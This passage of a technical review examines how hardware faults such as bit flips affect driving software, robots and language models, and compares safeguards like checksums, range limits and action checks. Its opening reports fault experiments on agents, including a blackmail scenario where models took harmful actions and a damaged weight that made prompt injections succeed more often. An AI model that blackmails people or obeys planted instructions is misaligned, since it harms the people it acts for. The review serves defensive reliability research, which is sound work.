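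The experiment also does not show how the fault had its effect. The model used the damaged weight for every token, and Rubey and colleagues did not trace which activations it changed. The model may have failed to recognise that the instruction came from a stranger, or it may have recognised this and complied anyway.

### Harmful actions

Agentic Misalignment has two scores: the grading model's verdict on the reply, and a stricter one called "harmful action". In the blackmail scenario, "harmful action" also requires the model's e-mail to contain the word "blackmail" or "leverage", so a fault could lower that score just by changing the wording of a threat.

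| Model | Harmful action, without → with faults | Grader's verdict, without → with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% → 42.2% | 38.9% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% → 3.4% | 11.1% → 6.7% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% → 4.5% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

Rubey and colleagues do not state how many runs these percentages are based on, but all six fault-free values are multiples of 1/18, which suggests 18 fault-free runs per model. The values with faults fit 89 or 90 runs. Qwen3.6 would then have taken harmful actions in 6 of 18 runs without faults and 38 of 90 with them.

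The 8.9-point increase could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval is about −15 to +33 points, and the p-value is about 0.5. The percentages would also fit 36 fault-free runs, but the p-value would still be about 0.36. With five faulty runs for each fault-free one, distinguishing an increase of this size from chance would take roughly 130 fault-free and 660 faulty runs.

The decreases in the other two models are even weaker evidence. The fault-free rate of 5.6% in each comes from one harmful action in 18 runs. If that run had ended without harm, the rate would have been zero, and faults would have appeared to make both models more dangerous. Pooling the three models gives harmful actions in 8 of 54 runs without faults (14.8%) and 45 of 268 with them (16.8%). These results are consistent with no effect, but also with an increase large enough to matter.

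### Why self-driving software masks most faults

Engineers had already studied faults in self-driving software, which acts and observes in a loop and whose failures can cause a collision. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a tool called DriveFI to inject faults into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulated traffic. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazard, meaning that the car never came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane.

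In 2,400 of those tests, they corrupted values in the GPU. The program crashed or froze in 7.35% of them, and 1.9% silently changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering. The car recovered every time, for several reasons:

- The software recalculates its commands many times a second from new sensor data, so a wrong command soon gives way to a correct one.
- Filters combine several sensors and smooth out sudden changes.
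- At most moments, there is enough room around the car for a small mistake.

The car could also correct an error after it had taken effect. In one test, corrupted throttle values for 30 consecutive camera frames made the car speed up, and it then braked harder than in the fault-free run until the difference was gone. In another test, the same kind of fault occurred when the car had too little time left to stop.

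To find such moments, Jha and colleagues defined a safety margin:

margin = distance to the nearest obstacle − distance needed to stop

A statistical model of the driving system was used to predict which faults would turn a positive safety margin into a negative one. In one example, another car changes lanes and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. A single fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collide. The same fault would probably have caused no collision a few seconds earlier, when the margin was still 20 metres.

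The search covered 41 types of fault at 7,200 moments in three simulated drives with Baidu's system, or 295,200 possible faults. It selected 561 of them in less than four hours. The simulator took another 54 hours to run those, and 460 caused hazards, all at 68 of the 7,200 moments.

The guided search used cruder faults than the GPU tests, such as setting the throttle to its maximum. But when the researchers injected such extreme values at random moments, once each, none caused a hazard, so the choice of moment mattered. If the search found most of the dangerous faults, about one in 640 on the list was dangerous, and several hundred random tests could easily miss them all.

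### When the damaged weight stays in the car

The DriveFI faults were temporary, lasting for 100 camera frames at most. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, instead flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and left them that way. New camera images don't remove this kind of fault, because the same damaged network interprets them. The researchers compared random bits with bits that they had searched for because of their effect on steering or acceleration:

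| Faulty bits | Start of the fault | Too close to the car ahead | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Searched | Dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% |

Here the location of the fault mattered much more than its timing, probably in part because a persistent error in a weight will still be there when a dangerous moment arrives.

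The 0.5% for random bits is two of the 400 simulations run for each method. It may also understate the danger of random faults, because these always flipped sign bits, while the search could also flip the more damaging exponent bits. A fairer baseline would have drawn the bit position at random too.

### Robots and game-playing agents

Some agents combine a language model that makes plans with a smaller network that carries them out. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into JARVIS-1, an agent of this kind that plays Minecraft. Its planner, with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a task such as making an iron sword into subtasks. Its controller, with 61 million parameters, uses the screen image to choose every movement. Success collapsed when about two in 100 million bits of the planner's calculations were wrong, but errors in the controller's calculations had this effect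 only when they reached about one in 10,000 bits.

Exposure to errors alone cannot explain this, because the controller runs often, and a thousand of its steps take about 19 times as many operations as one call to the planner. Xie and colleagues point out that one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps, while the controller gets a new image at every step and can correct itself. Several movements are also usually acceptable, so a slightly wrong choice may do no harm.

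The loop accounts for only part of the controller's advantage, because the two networks also differ internally. The planner has a few extremely large activations, and errors near them disrupt normalisation, as the ReaLM experiments had shown for other language models. When the researchers changed the planner's weights to spread out these activations without changing its fault-free output, its success rate under errors rose by about 40%.

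The effect of a controller error depended on what the agent was doing. A wrong movement sent it slightly off course while it was looking for trees, but an error while it was chopping one down could ruin the attempt, because chopping takes a series of precisely aimed strikes. Performance degraded more gradually on tasks that involved chasing animals, where the situation keeps changing anyway.

Other robots use a single vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped 300 random bits in the 8-bit weights of such a model. They found that it then completed 80% of a set of simulated tasks, compared with 88% without faults. They call the random flips harmless, but with 50 attempts per condition the margin of error is about 14 points, so a substantial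 loss is possible. The number format matters here too, since ten or more random flips produced NaNs in a related model with bfloat16 weights.

A real robot arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts when software imitated 100 random bit flips, compared with 14 of 20 without faults. With 100 deliberately chosen flips, it failed all 20. In simulation, between one and about 300 chosen flips were enough to cause failure, depending largely on how the model produces its movements.

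Robot experiments need many repetitions because the same robot model often succeeds once and fails the next time. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that between 28% and 58% of paired attempts ended differently with the same weights and random seeds. Using the lower figure, the formula for repeated samples gives a margin of 23 points for 20 attempts. The arm's apparent 10-point improvement under random flips is well within that margin, but its drop from 14 successes to none under chosen flips far exceeds it.

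## What propagation maps can say about where to put safeguards

Engineers rarely check every value a system computes, because checks take time and memory. A propagation map records how errors injected at each place and time change the output, which can help engineers decide where a check would be most useful. The idea comes from ordinary software, where engineers know all the modules and the connections between them.

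### Following errors from module to module

Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, define a module's error permeability as

permeability = P(error in an output | error in an input)

Engineers estimate a module's error permeability by injecting errors into its input and comparing the output with that of a fault-free run. They don't need to know how often errors occur, but the result depends on the module's workload and the type of error. A permeability of zero doesn't prove that the injected errors were harmless, because they may have left a wrong value inside the module that causes problems later.

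To find the probability that an error travels along a whole path, Hiller and colleagues multiply the permeabilities. If modules A, B and C pass on errors with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, the result is

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04

Now suppose that A also sends its result straight to C, and that C passes on errors from this second input with a probability of 0.5 too. If the two inputs act independently, the probability of a wrong output rises to

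0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.42

Correcting every error in A's output would lower this to zero, but correcting every error in B's output would lower it only to 0.40. An engineer who overlooked the second path might well check B's output instead of A's.

Multiplying permeabilities also assumes that an error's chance of passing through one module doesn't depend on whether it passed through the earlier ones. Suppose that modules A, B and C each pass on every error in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number and no others. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so each module has a permeability of 1/16, and the product is 1/4,096. But an error that gets through A also gets through B and C, so the true probability is 1/16, 256 times higher. The correct calculation uses the chance that C passes on errors that have already got through A and B.

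Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *On the Placement of Software Mechanisms for Detection of Data Errors*, applied the method to software that brakes aircraft on short runways. The software has six modules with 25 input-output pairs. The researchers had previously chosen seven signals to check based on experience, and the propagation analysis reduced these to four. The four checks kept the same coverage of errors in the system's inputs and used about 40% less memory. The researchers could not measure the running time, but they expected a similar reduction because each check takes about the same time.

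In *EPIC* (2004), Hiller, Jhumka and Suri report that coverage changed when they injected a different type of error. They also warn that an error that rarely propagates may still do severe damage when it does, so they distinguish the signals that errors are most likely to reach from those where errors do the most damage.

A transformer has too many paths to list. In a model with 32 blocks, an error can pass through each of the 64 attention and perceptron layers or bypass it along the residual stream. That gives 2⁶⁴ routes for a single token, not counting those that open when attention carries the error to other tokens. The model also takes its own output as input. Hiller and colleagues follow such a loop only once, but a language model repeats it for every token it generates. Researchers therefore usually inject an error in one place and measure its total effect on the answer.

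### Limits on the size of values

The most harmful bit flips tend to produce enormous numbers, which are easy to recognise. Ranger, a protection developed for image classifiers, runs the fault-free network on sample inputs and records the largest and smallest values in each layer. When the network is later in use, Ranger replaces any value outside those limits. In Yang's example, a fault turns a 1 into a 9 and Ranger sets it to 0, which leaves a much smaller error.

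For language models, suitable sample inputs may be unavailable, and recording the limits from them takes a lot of computation. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that instead records the limits while the model reads the prompt and produces its first token, then applies a scaled version of them to all later tokens. The tool protects only the layers with no scaling operation or activation function after them. In tests with computation faults on seven models, it reduced silent data corruption by an average of 92.92%.

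FT2 leaves the first token unprotected. Its developers consider this harmless because that stage takes little of the running time and tolerates faults well. But Huang and colleagues found that in multiple-choice tests, a computation fault did more damage at the first token than at any other stage. Few faults will occur there during a long answer, but a one-token answer gets no protection. The gap could also matter for refusals, since the steering experiments suggest that they depend heavily on the first few tokens. An extreme value during the first token could make the recorded limits too wide for the rest of the answer.

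Range limits cannot detect a wrong value of ordinary size. In the payment example, an activation of 1.2 instead of 0.3 would probably fall well within the limits.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum can reveal a wrong result even if its size is normal. Suppose the model multiplies a matrix of activations *A*, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights *W* to get *Y*. If the arithmetic is right, then

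(sum of the rows of *A*) × *W* = sum of the rows of *Y*

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *W* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). *Y* then has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rows of *A* add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by *W* gives (62, 72), which is also the sum of the rows of *Y*. If a bit flip turns the 22 into 150, the rows of *Y* add up to (62, 200), which no longer matches. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two results differ slightly even without a fault, so the check must allow small differences and misses errors below that size.

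This version of the check, which Huang and colleagues describe, cannot detect a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. If the 8 in *W* had become a 9 in memory, both sides would be (62, 78). Engineers can avoid this by adding up each row of *W* in advance, while the weights are known to be correct. In the example, the sums are 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by them gives 41 and 93, which should match the row sums of *Y*. With the wrong weight, the row sums of *Y* are 43 and 97.

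The second version also takes much less computation when the model produces one token at a time for a single user, because *A* then has only one row and the first version repeats the whole multiplication.

Huang and colleagues propose checking only the multiplications that keep a vector's length the same or reduce it, mainly attention's output projection and the down-projection. These account for 31 to 32% of the matrix work in their three models. Protecting them recovered between 80% and 90% of the accuracy lost to faults, depending on the model and task. They argue that these layers are weak because reducing a vector's length amplifies errors, but this explanation is doubtful. Even if it is wrong, the placement works in other models where the same layers are fragile.

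The coverage estimate of 80 to 90% may be too high for real hardware. If the tool chose each of the four kinds of matrix in a block equally often, the two protected kinds received half of the injected faults. Real computation faults would probably be spread more in proportion to the work each kind requires, so those two would receive only about 31%. Reweighting the faults accordingly reduces a coverage of 85% to about 72%.

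ReaLM, a design by Xie and colleagues for specialised AI chips, also saves computation by repeating a calculation only if errors are likely to harm the answer. It uses the checksum differences to estimate how large and frequent the errors are. This lets engineers run the chip at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. At one reduced voltage, errors in the attention keys of OPT-1.3B raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it.

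ReaLM used up to 36% less energy than earlier protections in the most error-tolerant components, but only 2 to 3% less in attention's output projection and the down-projection, where it could ignore few errors.

### Producing the first token twice

Because the first token is so sensitive to computation faults, Huang and colleagues also tested a check on that token instead of in a particular layer. After the model reads the prompt and produces its first token, it uses the KV cache to produce that token again from the last token of the prompt. If the two results differ, the software discards the run and starts over.

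The check caught 82.20% of the computation faults that would have lowered accuracy. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so the model produced the same wrong token both times. A corrupted weight could have the same effect, but the check was not tested on memory faults.

The method suits software that always picks the highest-scoring token, because with random sampling two fault-free runs can produce different tokens. It also covers only the start of an answer, so it wouldn't catch the wrong "7" in a payment order that began correctly.

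### Checking and repairing stored values

A fault in the KV cache usually produces answers that look like ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cache itself. Their software computes a checksum when it stores a block of the system prompt and verifies it before each use. In their earlier experiments, the check caught all 120 injected flips without a false alarm. It limits the harm to the batch of requests the server is processing when the flip occurs. At their error rate for trivia questions, a flip that would cause about 31 wrong answers in 10,000 requests would cause about 0.1 if confined to a batch of 32.

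The checksum cannot catch keys or values that the GPU computed wrongly, because it only checks whether they have changed since. Yamamoto and Matsuura offered their patch to vLLM's developers, who declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

Tahmasivand and colleagues check the weights with LM-Fix, which needs no map of vulnerable locations. After generating each answer and before the user sees it, the model processes a fixed test input. LM-Fix compares the numbers in the last layer with stored ones, and any difference indicates a fault. With a test input of 200 tokens, it caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of single bit flips, depending on the model. For five of the ten models, the detection rate fell short of the "more than 94%" in the paper's summary. Most missed flips were in low-order bits and did not noticeably change perplexity. LM-Fix also misses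 computation faults that end before the test begins.

When the test fails, LM-Fix searches for the damaged layer, then for the damaged rows and columns of its weights. It recovers the original values by solving equations with stored reference data, which take up 1.9 to 5% as much memory as the model. This was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

*BitFlipScope* can locate a damaged block even without a healthy copy of the model. In tests on two Llama models, it found the right block every time. The researchers then switched that block off:

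| Model | Accuracy on MMLU before the fault | With the fault | With the block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

Switching off the damaged block recovered 80 to 83% of the lost accuracy, and replacing the damaged weights from a healthy copy recovered all of it. The researchers had chosen flips that did great damage, which probably made the block easier to find. They measured only accuracy, so it is unclear how switching off a block would affect refusals.

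Comparing internal values can also locate software bugs. *Ekka* (2026) describes a tool that compares, step by step, a fast serving program with a slower, trusted implementation of the same model to find where their values first diverge. The tool costs about $30 per case and found four previously unknown errors, which the programs' developers confirmed.

### What the protections cost

The published costs are hard to compare, partly because researchers timed some protections and only estimated the cost of others.

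| Protection | Reported cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FT2 | 3.42% more running time | Timed |
| Selective checksums | 31 to 32% of the work of checking every matrix multiplication | Estimated from operation counts |
| ReaLM | About 1.4% more chip area and 1.8% more power | Estimated from a circuit design |
| First token twice | 3.37% longer wait for the first token | Timed |
| Cache checksums | Negligible loss of throughput | Measured in an earlier experiment |
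| LM-Fix with a 200-token test | 1.0 to 7.7% more running time, depending on the model | Timed |

The estimate for selective checksums may not predict the actual delay well. Huang and colleagues point out that inference spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, which a count of arithmetic operations does not include.

Some protections also reduce accuracy when there is no fault. Huang and colleagues ran Phi's down-projection with 8-bit integers, which tolerate bit flips better than floating-point numbers. On ARC, this raised accuracy under first-token faults from 81.76% to 83.01% but lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. The gain of 1.25 points outweighs the loss of 0.81 only if more than 39% of answers suffer such a fault:

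0.81 / (0.81 + 1.25) = 0.39

On BoolQ, the threshold is 31%. Real faults are far rarer than that, so this protection would cost accuracy overall.

### When the level of injection changes the ranking

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, compared Ranger with two other protections that limit activations. They tested the protections on three image classifiers, first by flipping bits directly in the weights or activations, and separately by altering GPU instructions to imitate a bit permanently stuck at 0 or 1. They matched the two kinds of test by the share of wrong bits.

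For the classifier ResNet18, the accuracies at the higher of two error rates were:

| Protection | No faults | Flipped bits in weights | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.14% | 30.66% | 67.27% |
| Ranger | 88.14% | 43.92% | 42.53% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.13% | 41.26% | 50.35% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.80% | 30.64% | 71.70% |

At the higher error rate, Ranger was the best protection against flipped weights but the worst against a stuck bit, where it scored about 25 points lower than no protection. Swap ReLU6 did best in the stuck-bit test, but it scored 15 points lower than no protection when there were no faults. At the lower error rate, Ranger did best in both tests.

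Esposito and colleagues conclude that injecting faults at the level of weights and activations gives misleading results. However, their two tests also used different kinds of fault. A stuck bit can corrupt the same calculation repeatedly, while random flips are scattered over the weights. The reversal might come from this difference as much as from the level of injection.

The tests of FT2 and of Huang and colleagues' protections changed weights or activations directly, so their results may not carry over to GPUs with permanent defects, which caused most of the incidents in ByteDance's records. Such tests also miss crashes and hangs, which limits on activations cannot prevent. In one of Esposito and colleagues' classifiers, up to 47.5% of register faults caused a crash or a hang.

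### From accuracy to refusals and actions

A map gives the probability that a fault at each location will cause a failure, so it changes when researchers change what counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues' map is based on accuracy. ReaLM also relies on such a map, with thresholds that Xie and colleagues set to allow a 0.3 rise in perplexity or a 0.5% loss of accuracy. Some of the errors ReaLM ignores might still weaken a refusal.

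In Rubey and colleagues' agent experiments, one damaged weight seemed to make prompt injections succeed more often without making the agent worse at its ordinary tasks. A map based on task success would have marked that weight as harmless.

A map for safeguards should also take account of how bad each failure is:

expected harm = faults at the location × P(failure | fault) × harm per failure

Suppose faults are equally common at two locations. At one, 5% of them cause a spelling mistake that costs the user 1 cent. At the other, 0.1% cause a wrong payment that costs $6,000. A fault at the first location is 50 times as likely to cause a failure, but its expected loss is 0.05 cents, compared with $6 at the second.

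Making such a map for an agent would take many more runs than researchers have used so far. A model with 32 blocks and seven weight matrices in each has 224 locations to test. Estimating an unsafe-action rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs per location, or about 340,000 in total. Rubey and colleagues made just over 4,300 runs with faults across three models.

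The clearest published maps from internal locations to unsafe actions come from driving software. Jha and colleagues found hazards at fewer than 1% of the moments they searched, so their map is more useful for deciding when to protect the car than where. Zhao and colleagues did identify locations, which were weight bits that usually made the car leave its lane when corrupted.

Work on the refusal direction in language models links a location in the model to a reply, but not to an action. Whether a harmful reply leads to a harmful action depends on the agent's tools and the software that carries out its commands. A propagation map for one agent might therefore be wrong for another agent that uses the same model.

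### Does a location tell engineers where to intervene?

Finding a damaged weight also shows where to make the repair. In the *BitFlipScope* experiments, replacing the damaged weights restored all the lost accuracy. But locating something the model has learned, such as a fact, doesn't necessarily show where to change it.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that causal tracing could not identify the best layer to edit, although Meng and colleagues' successful edit of a perceptron in the layers they had located had suggested that it could. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether an edit there would succeed. In one of several variants of the editing task, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

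The results are compatible because tracing restores an activation, whereas an edit changes a weight. An edit can succeed anywhere along the route from the question to the answer if it writes a strong enough signal into the residual stream, even in a layer that normally has little to do with the fact. Makelov and colleagues similarly found that a patch could change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

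Causal tracing can be defended as a way to study how a model recalls facts, but not as a way to choose where to intervene. Work on steering supports a similar distinction. A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction usually predicted the vector's harm well, but removing the overlap undid little of that harm. Engineers therefore have to test a safeguard in several places to find out where it works.

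### Checks on values, outputs and actions

A checksum tests whether the GPU multiplied correctly. If an agent misreads an ambiguous e-mail and decides to pay $7,200, every checksum will match because the model computed its bad decision correctly. Only a check on the text or the action could catch it. The table compares what each kind of check can detect:

| Problem | Internal values | Output text | Action |
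|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flip produces an enormous value | Range limits and checksums can detect it | The text may be gibberish | The software may reject a malformed command |
| A moderate arithmetic error turns $1,200 into $7,200 | A checksum can detect it if the error exceeds the rounding tolerance | The order looks normal | The amount does not match the invoice |
| A weight is damaged | A test input or precomputed checksum can detect it | Unusual answers may become more common | Only the resulting bad actions are visible |
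| The model misreads an e-mail on healthy hardware | The arithmetic is correct | A second reader may notice | The payment exceeds what the company owes |
| The agent obeys a planted instruction | The arithmetic is correct | The text may look helpful | The recipient is not on an approved list |
| The model gives dangerous advice | The arithmetic may be correct | A filter or human reader may notice | There may be no action to check |

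Checks on actions don't depend on knowing where in the model an error began. Payment software can compare a payment with its invoice whether the wrong amount came from a particle strike or a misunderstanding. But somebody has to anticipate the problem and write a rule for it, and the software needs trustworthy information to compare with. If the agent entered the same wrong amount in the invoice database, the payment will pass the check.

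Checks on internal values can stop an error before it affects anything, and they can show an operator which GPU to replace. A payment check would reveal a faulty GPU only if the GPU caused a wrong payment.

An operator who combines two kinds of check has to consider whether they tend to miss the same errors, as with modules A, B and C. Suppose range limits miss 10% of harmful errors and a payment check misses 20%. If the misses were independent, the two checks together would miss 2%. But range limits tend to miss moderate errors, which are more likely to produce a plausible payment order. If the payment check misses half of the errors that the range limits miss, the two together miss 5%.
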